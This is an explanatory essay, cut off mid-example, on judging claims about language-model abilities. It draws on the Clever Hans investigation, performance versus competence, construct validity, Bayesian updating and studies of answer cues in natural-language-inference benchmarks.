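# How to dispute a claimed language-model ability on evidence

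## Capability claims and the case of Clever Hans

A capability attribution is the claim that an artificial intelligence (AI) system has a stated ability, such as adding whole numbers or reasoning from premises to a conclusion. People usually base this claim on the system's answers. For example, a language model gets several hundred addition problems right, and someone concludes that it can add. The conclusion may well be true, but the observer sees only the answers and infers that the ability produced them. Most disputes about what language models can do are about this inference.

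A language model is, at its simplest, a program that continues text. Developers adjust its billions of numbers until it predicts well what comes next in a very large body of writing, then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. The term has since widened. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) also applies it to large models that handle computer code, images or commands to other software, provided they use the transformer, the neural-network design behind nearly all current systems.

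Developers compare models using benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, and it is usually named after an ability, such as arithmetic, analogy or common sense. The name is not evidence that the benchmark measures that ability. Psychologists use the term construct validity for how well a test measures the ability it was designed to measure, and they expect the test's makers to demonstrate it by experiment. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2025), in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, argues that most AI benchmarks lack construct validity because their scores poorly predict what a system does outside the test.

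### Performance and competence

Cognitive scientists have long distinguished what a system does on a test from what it is able to do. The linguist Noam Chomsky called these performance and competence in 1965. Competence is often described as what a person knows, and performance as the behavior that shows it. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) avoid the word "knowledge", since a critic could object that only humans have any. They define performance as how closely a system's behavior matches a standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. These definitions apply to a horse or a program as well as to a person.

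A student who cannot add may still pass a written addition test by copying from a neighbor or memorizing the answer sheet, and a student who can add may fail because she panicked, misread the instructions or ran out of time. The teacher therefore cannot tell from the mark alone whether a student can add. To find out, the teacher has to change something about the test, for example by moving the student to another desk, writing new problems or giving her another hour.

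Millière and Rathkopf illustrate the distinction between performance and competence with a student who passes by cheating and a student who fails from anxiety despite knowing the material. They observe that researchers who study language models readily suspect that a model has succeeded without competence, but hardly ever that it has failed despite having it. The distinction does not justify this imbalance.

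On their account, generality distinguishes a competent system from a cheat. They contrast a lookup table with a general method of addition. A program that stores the answers to all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 will score perfectly on any test within that range, but it cannot answer 100 plus 1. A program with a general method can handle both, and it counts as competent even if its method looks nothing like the one children learn at school. A test confined to numbers from 0 to 99 cannot tell the two programs apart, however many questions it contains.

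The phrase "ideal conditions" is a weakness in the definition, because someone defending an ability can always ask for better conditions after a failure, and someone denying it can call any help a crutch. Setting the conditions before the test and then varying them one at a time addresses both problems. Psychologists learned much of what they know about doing this from a horse called Clever Hans.

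### The horse and the commission

Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher in Berlin, spent four years giving his horse Hans school lessons with wooden pins, a counting frame and a chart of letters. In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst (1911) described the exhibitions, held around noon each day and free of charge. Von Osten or a visitor asked questions in German, and Hans tapped out the answers with his right forefoot, getting bread or carrots when he was right. For two fifths plus one half, he tapped nine times and then ten. For the factors of 28, he tapped 2, 4, 7, 14 and 28. He also gave dates, read clocks, named musical notes and spelled words by tapping each letter's row and place on the chart. Experienced teachers put him at the level of a child of 13 or 14.

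Many people suspected a trick and pointed to von Osten's hat, his long coat, or the hand that went into the pocket with the carrots. Others credited Hans with an exceptional memory, or thought he picked up rays from his master's brain. But a zoologist and traveler named Schillings, who came to the courtyard as a skeptic in July 1904, learned to handle the horse and got correct answers when von Osten was away. Other visitors also got correct answers. This was hard to explain as a trick, because many respectable people would have had to use a secret code without having learned it.

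In September, thirteen men met to look into the charge of trickery. They included a circus manager, the director of the Berlin zoo, a veterinarian, teachers, a physiologist and Carl Stumpf, who directed the Psychological Institute of the University of Berlin. One man watched von Osten's head, another his eyes and another his right hand, while the circus manager watched him as a whole. Nobody saw a signal. On September 12 they declared intentional signs out of the question under the conditions of their tests, and said they thought the same of unintentional signs "of the kind which are at present familiar." They recommended a serious investigation.

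The 1904 commission asked whether anyone was cheating and concluded that no one was. This ruled out one alternative to the claim that Hans could calculate, but left all the others, including that the questioner was unknowingly giving signs of an unfamiliar kind. Stumpf thought such signs possible, but guessed at a faint whisper through the nose. He did not believe a horse could see movements that a circus manager had missed. The commission did not declare that Hans could think, though Stumpf complained in the introduction to Pfungst's book that much of the public believed it had. The misreading persists in Mitchell's retelling, in which the 1904 study found the horse's abilities genuine.

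### The experiments in the courtyard

Stumpf's fuller investigation ran from October 13 to November 29. His colleague Erich von Hornbostel kept the records, and Pfungst ran the experiments. They put up a canvas tent in the courtyard to keep out onlookers. Hans would answer about forty people to some extent, but he answered only von Osten and Schillings reliably, so Pfungst befriended the horse until it answered him as readily as it did them. Pfungst could then run most of the trials without the two men, whose honesty was in dispute.

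In the main experiment, someone set Hans a problem to which no one present knew the answer. Pfungst explained in the book what each result would mean. If Hans still answered correctly, von Osten was right to conclude that the horse could think. If Hans failed, he depended on some stimulus from the people around him, and the next step was to find out which of his senses received it.

For number reading, an experimenter held up cards so that only Hans could see the figures. For addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans heard both. The experimenters mixed these trials with others in which the questioner knew the answer. If Hans had been tired or upset by the tent, he should have done badly on both kinds of trial.

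| Task | Correct when the questioner knew the answer | Correct when the questioner did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a number on a card | 98% of 42 trials | 8% of 49 trials |
| Finding a written word in a row | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Counting balls on a frame | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

The wrong answers were informative too. In one run with von Osten as questioner, Hans tapped 14 times for an 8 that von Osten had not seen, then 8 times once von Osten had seen the card. He tapped 8 times for a hidden 4 and 17 times for a hidden 10. An animal waiting for a signal to stop would be expected to overshoot like this.

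The result of one calendar test could have been mistaken for a trace of real knowledge. Hans gave the right weekday for 4 dates out of 14, but the horse's keeper was standing by and said afterward that he had known the weekday in exactly those four cases. Hans failed on dates further off, which the keeper could not work out.

Pfungst suspected similar leaks behind the successes that other people reported. Grabow, a retired school official, had published many correct answers to questions whose answers the questioner supposedly did not know. Pfungst could not check these trials, because Grabow had not described the conditions fully enough, but said he had no doubt that precautions had been missing. He asserted this without proof, though the incident with the keeper makes it reasonable.

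Pfungst then tested which sense Hans was using. He fitted Hans with large blinders and stood to one side, where Hans could hear but not see him, then stepped into view and set the same problem again. Hans was right in 89 percent of 56 trials when he could see the questioner, but in only 2 of 35 when he could not. Pfungst separately counted another 11 trials in which nobody could tell whether Hans had glimpsed the questioner. Hans wore the blinders throughout, so discomfort could not explain the difference.

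An earlier attempt at this experiment could easily have misled people. The blinders von Osten first supplied were too small, and Hans, who constantly strained to see his questioner, could often peer around them. In 39 of 108 trials, Pfungst could not decide whether Hans had seen anything, and Hans was right in 72 percent of those. Von Osten counted them as blindfolded trials. By his count, Hans got about half of his "unseen" problems right, and the results no longer support a visual signal. Newspapers reported that Hans could answer with his eyes covered.

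### The signal

Pfungst found the signal by watching von Osten. Hans answered questions by tapping his foot, and the questioner would lean forward a little to watch it. Hans began tapping when the questioner leaned forward. When the taps reached the expected number, the questioner relaxed and their head jerked up slightly. Hans then stopped and drew his foot back. Pfungst estimated that von Osten's head moved at most a fifth of a millimeter.

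A cue is a feature of the question or setting that points to the answer without use of the ability under test. The questioner's posture was such a cue, and it explained much of what had impressed visitors. Hans tapped faster when the answer was a large number because people leaned further forward when they expected a long count. Admirers had taken the faster tapping to mean that he knew how far he had to go. When Pfungst had Hans tap to 20 and bent lower halfway through, the tapping sped up in 31 of 34 trials. Hans also had trouble with the number 1, though he seemed able to handle fractions. This makes sense if the questioner had to tense up and relax again within a single tap.

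The questioner's head might still have been moving in response to the horse, so the experimenters tried to establish which moved first. One observer timed the head with a stopwatch and another timed the hoof. When Schillings or Pfungst was the questioner, the head nearly always moved first. The measurements for von Osten were poor, and in only three of six series did the head move first in more than half of the trials. Pfungst attributed this to von Osten's small movements and the observers' lack of practice, which is plausible, but timing alone would not have established that the horse was responding to the questioner's head.

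The decisive evidence came from controlling the signal deliberately. When Pfungst lowered his head without asking anything, Hans began to tap in 29 of 30 trials. When Pfungst asked for 13 but stayed bent until he had counted 20, Hans tapped 20 times. When he asked for the sum of 3 and 4 but kept still until the count reached 14, Hans tapped 14 times. Twenty-six trials of this kind gave the same result. Hans followed the questioner's movement even when it signaled the wrong number and the questioner knew the right one.

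Hans gave other answers by fetching a colored cloth from a row, and his mistakes there also suggested that he was following the questioner's movements. Von Osten turned his head and body toward the cloth he wanted, and Hans walked in that direction. In 73 percent of his 63 errors with von Osten, Hans chose the cloth next to the right one, whatever its color. Pfungst got nearly the same pattern in his own trials. If Hans had been confusing colors, he should have mixed up similar ones.

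Pfungst found that Hans responded to the movement of the questioner's head, so Pfungst could turn his back on the horse and still get correct answers. Many later accounts, including Mitchell's, say instead that Hans read the questioner's face. Stumpf published the explanation on December 9, 1904, less than three months after the commission's statement, although Mitchell writes that the puzzle took four years to solve. Pfungst's full account came out in German in 1907.

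### Pfungst takes the horse's part

If the signal was a habit of von Osten's, that still did not explain why Hans answered strangers. The strangers would all have had to make the same movement, without being taught it and without noticing.

Pfungst tested this in the laboratory by taking the horse's role. A volunteer stood beside him and concentrated on a number, usually between 1 and 10. Pfungst tapped and stopped when he thought he saw a final signal. He tried this with twenty-five people of different ages and occupations, including children of five or six. All but two made the movement. They knew that he was watching them but not what he was watching for, and they reported being aware of having moved in only a few cases.

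Pfungst's mistakes resembled the horse's. He often stopped one tap early or late, and he too had trouble with the number 1. Unlike the horse, he could compare notes with the volunteer. In one trial, the volunteer intended 2 and Pfungst stopped at 3. The volunteer separately wrote down that they had stopped thinking of the number too late, at 3. Lapses in the questioner's concentration caused the horse's errors of one unit, which had looked like mistakes in arithmetic.

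So as not to rely only on his own eyes, Pfungst then attached levers to the heads of four volunteers and recorded their movements on a revolving drum of smoked paper. The upward jerk of the head averaged about one millimeter. His own hand stopped about three tenths of a second after the jerk, the same delay he had estimated for the horse. Two of the volunteers knew what he was looking for, and they grew self-conscious and the movement faded. With one of them, Pfungst's success rate dropped from 73 percent in 90 trials to 20 percent in 20 trials.

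So the movement was common, involuntary and visible to a trained observer. If nearly everyone gives the signal without meaning to, we should expect the horse to answer honest strangers correctly. Its defenders' best argument had been that these correct answers seemed to rule out a signal, and that argument no longer held.

### Why the experiments settled the question

Before October 1904, it was plausible either that Hans worked out the answers or that he responded to something the questioner did. Either explanation would lead one to expect correct answers in an ordinary exhibition, so another thousand of them would have given no reason to prefer one over the other. The visitors who came back day after day and left more convinced each time therefore had no good reason for their growing confidence.

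The two accounts lead to different predictions when the questioner does not know the answer. A horse that calculates should do just as well when the questioner cannot see the card, whereas a horse that follows the questioner should fail at easy and hard problems alike, in spelling and music as well as arithmetic. Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer, as one could have predicted from the second account.

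Von Osten replied that Hans could tell when a questioner didn't know the answer, lost respect for him and played games. The experiment with hidden cards cannot refute this, because Hans would also do worse with such a questioner if von Osten were right, but two other experiments can. In one, Hans wore large blinders and failed even though the questioners knew the answer. In the other, Pfungst knew that 3 and 4 make 7 but held his position until the count reached 14, and Hans tapped 14. Von Osten's theory explains neither result. The case that Hans relied on a signal from the questioner rests on both results together, since he failed when the signal was removed and gave a matching wrong answer when it was false.

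Another objection was that the investigators had spoiled a thinking horse by training him to watch for movements. Stumpf answered that Hans was still doing decimals and dates for von Osten as brilliantly as before. For the objection to be right, Hans would have had to switch from calculating to reading signals during the few weeks of the investigation, with no visible change in his exhibitions.

Stumpf had said from the start that he would accept conceptual thought in a horse if a careful examination left no other explanation. He rejected the claim about Hans because of the trial results, and different results would have reversed his verdict. When Hans first failed in the blinders, von Osten was astonished and furious with the horse, but the next day he believed as firmly as ever. When Stumpf told him the findings, he forbade further experiments because, he said, the inquiry had been meant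 to confirm his theories.

### What the result left open

Pfungst concluded flatly that Hans could not read, count or calculate. His trials establish beyond reasonable doubt that Hans did not produce the correct answers by calculating. The claim that Hans had no grasp of number at all goes slightly further than this evidence. Four years of being rewarded with carrots had taught him to watch people, and he spent the trials in blinders struggling to see them. While occupied with that strategy, he might not have revealed another. But nothing in the record suggests that he could calculate, and the burden of proof lay with those who believed he could.

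The two investigators drew different conclusions about animals in general. In the report of December 1904, Stumpf took the failure of such a patient teacher as support for the old philosophical view that animals, at least up to the level of hoofed mammals, cannot think in concepts. Pfungst doubted that Hans was a normal specimen, since domestic horses spend most of their lives tied up in dark stalls. He also refused to rule out traces of conceptual thought in the animals nearest to humans, and added that nobody had yet proposed a suitable method for detecting it. Pfungst's position was the stronger one, because one horse taught by one man with one method is weak evidence about all hoofed animals and no evidence about apes.

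The inquiry also found an ability that nobody had been looking for. Hans responded accurately to head movements at distances of up to three and a half meters, and with von Osten he responded to movements that a roomful of observers, including a circus professional, had failed to see. Pfungst thought that horses see movement much better than people do, and that Hans had also developed unusual powers of attention. This skill was real, and it was how Hans answered arithmetic questions correctly every day, rather than by the arithmetic ability claimed for him.

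Researchers now call it the Clever Hans effect when a system succeeds by following cues and observers mistake its success for the ability under test. Mitchell concludes that researchers should design control experiments around the other strategies that could have produced the same behavior, a practice she considers routine in the study of infants and animals but largely neglected in AI. The wording of a written question can give away the answer, just as a questioner's posture can. Both the student's test and the horse's sums can therefore be checked by identifying another way to get the right answer, then finding conditions under which that method would fail but the claimed ability would not.

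Language models in 2026 prove theorems that mathematicians had left open. Disputes about them now usually concern which ability a success shows and how far that ability extends, and seldom whether a model can succeed at something difficult.

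## State the claim and say in advance what would count against it

Suppose two people disagree about whether a language model can do arithmetic. One has seen it add hundreds of prices correctly, and the other has seen it get the product of two twelve-digit numbers wrong. These observations don't contradict each other. To settle the disagreement, the two people first have to agree on a narrower claim and on the results that would count against it.

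### Turning "can do arithmetic" into a testable claim

A claim about arithmetic has to name the operations and the size of the numbers. A table can hold the sum of every pair of two-digit numbers, but there are about 8 × 10²³ pairs of twelve-digit numbers, too many for any system to store. Someone who suspects memorization should therefore insist on large numbers, which are unnecessary if the model is only needed for shopping bills.

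The claim also needs to state how accurate the model must be. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) credits a model with a capability on a problem only if its chance of solving the problem reaches a chosen threshold, which separates reliable solving from lucky guesses. A short test cannot check a high threshold, because a model that solves a problem three times out of four will still succeed on ten attempts in a row about one time in eighteen.

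If the model may use a calculator or write code, right answers show that it can pick a tool and use it properly. That may be all a customer needs, but it is a different ability from multiplying. The length of the chain of thought, the intermediate text a model writes before its answer, also affects which ability is being tested. A model with room for several pages can write out long multiplication line by line; otherwise it has to produce the digits straight away, which is closer to mental arithmetic.

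The claim that a model does something "as well as people" is incomplete until someone says which people and what help they had. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that human participants may get instructions, practice trials and attention checks, while researchers test models "zero-shot", without worked examples. A model that does worse in such a comparison may do so because it had less help.

The full claim might be that the model, without a calculator or code and with up to 2,000 words of working, gives the exact product of two random six-digit numbers at least 95 percent of the time, and does no worse than adults who have pencil, paper and the same instructions. Thirty or more errors in 400 problems would count against the 95 percent figure, because a model that was right exactly 95 percent of the time would make that many in only about one test in fifty.

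### What it means for a model to have a capability

The philosophers Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, use the example of Kevin, who sorts vases into genuine Ming and forgeries. If Kevin gets one vase right, he may have been lucky. If he gets several wrong in a badly lit room, he may still have the skill. If he gets nearly all of them right, he may have memorized these vases, or be sorting them by condition when the forgeries happen to be shabbier. A definition of capability should therefore require reliable success, allow for failures under poor conditions and exclude success by coincidence.

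Harding and Sharadin separate the problem from the way an evaluator presents it. For two-digit addition, the problem is a pair of numbers, and the model succeeds if its output matches their sum. The background conditions include the wording of the question, the method of splitting text into tokens (the chunks a model processes), and the rule for picking each next token. They count only the trained network as the model, but concede that this is largely a convention. The choice affects how a claim should be worded. If a filter blocks every harmful answer, the network still has the ability to write them, although the product as sold does not.

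On a simple definition, a model has a capability if it reliably succeeds under some set of background conditions. Harding and Sharadin reject this because it lets coincidences in. If a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, then asks for 23 plus 34, the model gives the right answer without adding. Harding and Sharadin instead say that a model has a capability if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at the task. Their cruder version is that the model would reliably succeed if it "tried", a word they put in quotation marks because they do not assume that models have intentions.

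To find out whether an output is directed at addition, the evaluator makes two changes to the prompt. Replacing 23 with 24 should change the answer, and replacing "plus" with "the sum of" should not. The model instructed to say 57 fails the first check because it would still say 57. In Harding and Sharadin's protocol, the evaluator chooses a check of this kind in advance and applies it to every output under several sets of conditions, then discards the outputs that fail and counts successes among the rest.

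Discarding outputs is risky because it can inflate a model's score. Suppose a model multiplies correctly on a fifth of the problems and produces random digits on the rest. The random digits fail the check, so the evaluator discards them and the model gets a perfect score. Harding and Sharadin warn against claims about an ability in areas where the model "tries" on only a narrow range of problems, which helps, but the evaluator should also report how many outputs were discarded. The phrase "some set of background conditions" needs similar care. Nobody can test every set, so a negative verdict covers only the conditions the evaluator tried.

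### How finely to define the ability

Even a claim that is precise about all of this can settle the dispute by how it defines the ability. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, call this the specificity problem and illustrate it with belief. People usually feel uncomfortable when evidence contradicts what they believe. If a very fine-grained definition of belief includes that discomfort, a system without it may have no beliefs at all. A very coarse definition attributes beliefs to anything that makes simple assertions or adjusts its behavior to context, which would include a chess computer.

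Addition raises the same difficulty. A critic could add a requirement about method and define addition as writing numbers in columns and carrying the ones. A model that adds some other way would then fail by definition, but so would a person who works out 99 plus 47 as 100 plus 46. A defender could narrow the range of problems and define addition as giving correct sums for numbers up to 99, in which case a table of stored answers would count as able to add.

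Grzankowski and colleagues offer no formula for the right level. Which features are essential to an ability, and which merely accompany it in people, depends on one's theory of the ability. A rough check is to try the definition on undisputed cases. If it excludes competent adults or admits the table of stored answers, it needs changing. Some definitions exclude machines simply for being machines, and no arithmetic test is relevant to those.

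Splitting the ability into parts also helps. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats a capability as a stable pattern of performance across "slices", groups of test items with similar conditions, regardless of which benchmark the items came from. Addition with carrying could be one slice and addition without carrying another. Two people who disagree about the word "arithmetic" can still agree on which slices a model handles. But they should choose the slices before seeing the results. Otherwise, the defender can put each failure in a slice of its own and exclude it from the claim.

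### The robustness argument

A common way to challenge a capability attribution is to change a problem in some way that should not matter to anyone who has the ability, such as new names in a word problem, and see whether the model still succeeds. Researchers call such a change a perturbation. Grzankowski and colleagues set out the reasoning in three steps:

1. If a model has an ability, it should perform robustly on every type of task for which that ability is enough.
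2. The model fails on some task of that type.
3. We should therefore lower our confidence that the model has the ability, because the ability is no longer the best explanation of its successes.

One example is a student who scores well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but at chance on other instructors' tests, which makes the tutor suspect cheating or memorized answers.

The first step has to be an expectation, not a law without exceptions. If it were such a law, a single failure would refute the attribution, and people would fail that standard too. Many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know the story is about Noah. People also commit the conjunction fallacy, judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. Psychologists conclude only that people sometimes use other methods, not that they are incapable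 of judging such probabilities. With an expectation, a failure counts against the ability only to the extent that it is less likely with the ability than without it. An auxiliary factor, meaning a cause of failure that is not part of the ability, can make failure likely whether or not the ability is present.

The third step is also slightly too strong. A failure on twelve-digit products makes multiplication a worse explanation of success on six-digit ones only if a rival explanation can account for those successes, as cheating and memorization did for the student. Without a plausible rival, the failure may only show the limit of the ability.

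### A worked calculation

Probabilities show how much a given result should move someone. Suppose an evaluator thinks it equally likely that a model has an ability and that it relies on a cue alone. The model passes a test that contains the cue. The evaluator judges that a model with the ability would pass with probability 0.95, and a model using only the cue with probability 0.8. Bayes' rule gives the new confidence:

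(0.5 × 0.95) ÷ (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.54

The model was nearly as likely to pass under either explanation, so the pass barely helps decide between them. The evaluator then runs a second test without the cue. A model with the ability should pass it with probability 0.9, and a model that had relied on the cue should pass with probability 0.3, perhaps by guessing. The table shows three possible outcomes, each starting from a 0.54 probability that the model has the ability. In the last one, another factor, such as a confusing answer format, gives even a model with the ability a 50 percent chance of failing.

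| Result of the second test | Probability with the ability | Probability with a cue alone | New confidence in the ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.78 |
| Failure | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.15 |
| Failure, with the auxiliary factor | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.46 |

The same failure can thus be strong evidence or almost none. The last row assumes that the confusing format leaves the cue-follower's chances unchanged. If the format instead spoils the same share of right answers for the cue-follower as for a model with the ability, the cue-follower becomes 83 percent likely to fail, and a failure lowers confidence a little further, to 0.42. A pass would still raise confidence to 0.78, because passing remains three times as likely with the ability as without it. A badly designed format therefore weakens evidence from failures more than evidence from passes.

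These probabilities have to be written down before the test. After a failure, a defender can nearly always think of an auxiliary factor, which moves the verdict from 0.15 back to 0.46 without any new data. A critic can likewise decide after a pass that the test must have contained a cue. Either suggestion may be correct, but it needs its own test.

People with different initial estimates will still disagree after one result. Someone who gave the ability a 90 percent chance at the outset would be at 60 percent after the model passed the first test and failed the second, while the evaluator who started at even odds would be at 15. Both estimates have fallen a long way, and further tests would bring them closer together. The exception is someone who starts at zero, because no result can raise a probability of zero.

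The calculation covers only two explanations. If the model had seen the questions during training, neither column would describe it, and a pass on the second test would wrongly raise confidence. Repeating a test does not help much either. The results are far from independent, because a model that exploits a cue on one question will probably exploit it on the next hundred.

### Whether the test measures the ability

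Everything above assumes that the problems are a fair sample of the claimed ability. Whether they are is a question of construct validity, which is fairly simple for six-digit multiplication but much harder for something like reasoning, because people disagree about what reasoning includes. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares three accounts of construct validity from psychology and defends the oldest, which Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955.

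On their account, an ability gets its meaning from a nomological network, a web of stated relations between that ability, other abilities and test scores. Freiesleben turns this into a procedure:

1. Write down the network, including the narrow tasks that make up the ability and its expected relations to other abilities.
2. Build a benchmark for each task, and check that its questions represent the task, that it agrees with other benchmarks of the same task, and that it predicts the outcomes people want to use it for.
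3. Combine the task scores into a score for the ability, and check whether it correlates with other abilities as the network predicts.
4. Where theory and scores conflict, revise the benchmarks or the network.

Freiesleben gives an example based on a theory of human abilities in which reasoning consists of tasks such as continuing number sequences and solving syllogisms. Under this theory, reasoning scores should rise with working memory scores and be unrelated to emotional intelligence scores. If a model scores very high on reasoning and very low on working memory, either a test or the theory is wrong, but the scores alone are not enough to tell which. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first, because benchmark design is still immature. That is a sensible starting point, but a critic who always blames the benchmark would never have to revise the theory.

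Denny Borsboom's causal account is stricter: a test is valid only if the ability exists and differences in it cause differences in scores. Freiesleben objects that it is unclear what it would mean for reasoning to exist inside a language model, and that studies of models' internal workings have mostly explained narrow behavior. But *Establishing Construct Validity* includes addition among its examples. For an ability that narrow, the causal standard may be possible to meet, and it is the better standard because it rules out high scores that come from something other than the ability.

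Samuel Messick and Michael Kane instead ask whether the evidence supports a particular interpretation and use of the scores. This approach suits practical decisions, such as whether to let a model fill in tax forms, but Freiesleben objects that it gives little help in saying what reasoning is. Freiesleben also acknowledges that the three accounts can work together. An evaluator can use the network to define the ability, draw on causal evidence where it exists, and ask Kane's question when someone wants to act on the score.

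Existing benchmarks do poorly on the third step. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings. Rankings on reasoning benchmarks agreed with rankings on knowledge benchmarks about as well as with rankings on other reasoning benchmarks, so the two labels did not identify different things. Among reasoning, comprehension and safety benchmarks, a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept did. When BBQ, a social bias benchmark, was scored for accuracy, its rankings agreed more closely with those of reasoning benchmarks than with those of other bias benchmarks.

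This does not prove that reasoning and knowledge are the same in language models. Larger models tend to be better at nearly everything, which would produce high correlations even between separate abilities, and Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove the effect of general ability. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that standard statistical methods for extracting abilities from benchmark scores often recover little more than model size. Kearns's alternative treats size as influencing abilities and abilities as influencing scores, and allows for measurement error. It predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better than a rival method, which condenses benchmark scores into a few capability estimates and substitutes them for size in the formulas that relate size to performance.

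Correlations are also of limited use in a dispute about a single model, because they describe how a test behaves across many models, any one of which may have memorized the answers. If all the models rely on the same cue, the correlations may still match the theory's predictions.

### Two checklists from animal and infant research

Psychologists who study animals and infants cannot find out what their subjects can do by asking them, so they have long relied on careful controls. Two recent publications, Mitchell's *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* and Rane, Kirkman and colleagues' *Position* (2025), list these psychologists' practices for AI researchers.

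| Mitchell | Rane and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Watch for your own tendency to see human traits | No separate item, but a warning under control conditions |
| Doubt every hypothesis, including your own, and control for other strategies | Design control conditions with an adversarial attitude |
| Vary the test items | Establish robustness to variations in stimuli |
| Be curious about mechanisms | Keep claims about mechanism apart from claims about behavior |
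| Consider performance versus competence | Meet the system where it is, while noting its limits |
| Analyze failures and welcome negative results | Study types of failure, beyond pass and fail |

The lists match closely, but Mitchell drew partly on Rane and colleagues, so the agreement is not independent. The most useful difference concerns mechanism. Mitchell wants researchers to investigate it, and Rane and colleagues add a way to word a claim when the mechanism is unknown. Adult meerkats give their pups injured prey to practice on, and biologists call this "functional" teaching because they do not know whether the adults represent what the pups know. Likewise, until someone finds out how a model passes tests about other people's beliefs, researchers could say it has "functional" theory of mind.

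Animal studies show how much work a good control can take. In a 1967 experiment, chimpanzees learned to pick the picture that matched one they had just seen, and were right more than 90 percent of the time. Further tests showed that they had learned 17 separate rules for particular pictures and no general rule of matching. Elizabeth Brannon and Herbert Terrace needed seven sets of pictures to test whether macaques could judge number, because controlling for one shortcut, such as the total dark area, could create another.

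Mitchell's main example from infant research has been disputed for years. In 2007, researchers reported that infants preferred a puppet that helped another climb a hill to one that pushed it down. In 2012, a second group noticed that the climber bounced at the top only in the helping scene. When they moved the bounce to the other scene, infants preferred the puppet that pushed the climber down. The first team replied in 2015 that the new scenes may have hidden the climber's goal. In 2024, a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference. Each group said what the rival explanation implied and built a test around it.

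Both lists also guard against unfair failures. Early researchers concluded that dogs could not keep track of hidden objects, because the dogs failed to find a reward that an experimenter had moved inside a container. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025) report in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* that the container had distracted the dogs, and that several other measures now suggest they have the ability.

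Neither list has an item for writing down the claim and the result that would defeat it. An experiment in a draft of *Position* shows why both should. The researchers tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on transitive inference, the step from "A is bigger than B" and "B is bigger than C" to "A is bigger than C". It answered all of the simplest questions correctly, but was right only 40 percent of the time, roughly chance, when it had to infer the order of seven words from feedback on earlier choices. They concluded that it had no generalizable ability to do transitive inference. However, the harder task also required the model to combine feedback from 60 training trials, and a defender could reasonably say that this was a separate skill. If the researchers had specified beforehand whether transitive inference included orders learned from feedback, their definition would have settled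 that objection.

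## Check whether cues give the answer away

People who write test questions can put cues in them without knowing it, as von Osten did with his head movements. To attribute a model's success to a cue, an evaluator has to show three things:

1. The cue predicts the right answer, so a system with no other information would beat guessing.
2. The model's successes track the cue. It does better on questions where the cue points to the right answer than on questions where it doesn't.
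3. The successes depend on the cue. When the evaluator removes the cue, or makes it point to a wrong answer, the model's score drops.

Finding a cue that predicts a test's answers doesn't show that a model used it. Suppose that most statements containing the word "always" on a true-or-false history exam are false. A student who knows history will get those questions right without noticing the pattern, so the pattern alone is no reason to lower her mark. If she does better on the "always" questions than on the rest, that is some evidence that she used the word, but those questions may also be easier. The teacher can find out by rewriting the questions so that half of the "always" statements are true.

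### Classifiers that see only part of the question

Much of this method comes from work on natural language inference. In this task, a system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). Doing this properly requires the premise, so Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues withheld it and trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone (*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, 2018). In a partial-input test like this one, the evaluator withholds something the ability requires and sees how much of the score remains.

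The classifier got 67 percent right on a dataset called SNLI, where always giving the most common answer would have scored 34 percent. On MultiNLI, a more varied dataset, it got 52 to 54 percent right, compared with 35 percent for always giving the most common answer.

The cues came from the way people wrote the hypotheses. Online workers saw a premise and had to quickly invent one hypothesis of each kind. To contradict a premise, they often used words like "nobody" and "no", or described someone sleeping. For a neutral hypothesis, they added a purpose or a cause, which made the sentence longer. For entailment, they used more general words, such as "animal" instead of "dog". The instructions may have encouraged this, since their example turned two dogs running through a field into "animals outdoors."

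Gururangan and colleagues then checked whether real inference models did better on the questions the classifier got right. The best of three models scored 93 percent on those SNLI questions and 73 percent on the others. They concluded that such models rely heavily on the cues. The gap supports this, but 73 percent is about twice what guessing would give, so the models must also have used something the classifier missed, whether inference or subtler cues. The study also didn't change any cues, so the questions the classifier got wrong may have been harder for other reasons.

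Gururangan and colleagues suggest balancing cues across the answers instead of deleting the questions that contain them. If an evaluator deletes every contradiction that contains "no", the word remains mostly in the other two classes and becomes a cue to those. Having language models write the questions doesn't help much either. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), classifiers that saw only the hypotheses also did well on three datasets written by language models. Classifiers trained on one model's sentences did better on another model's sentences than on those written by people, which suggests that the models leave similar cues.

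### Balancing the cue

A year later, Niven and Kao did change the cues, in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (2019). They studied a test in which a model is given a claim, a reason, and two possible assumptions, called warrants, and must pick the one that connects the reason to the claim. In one example, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do.

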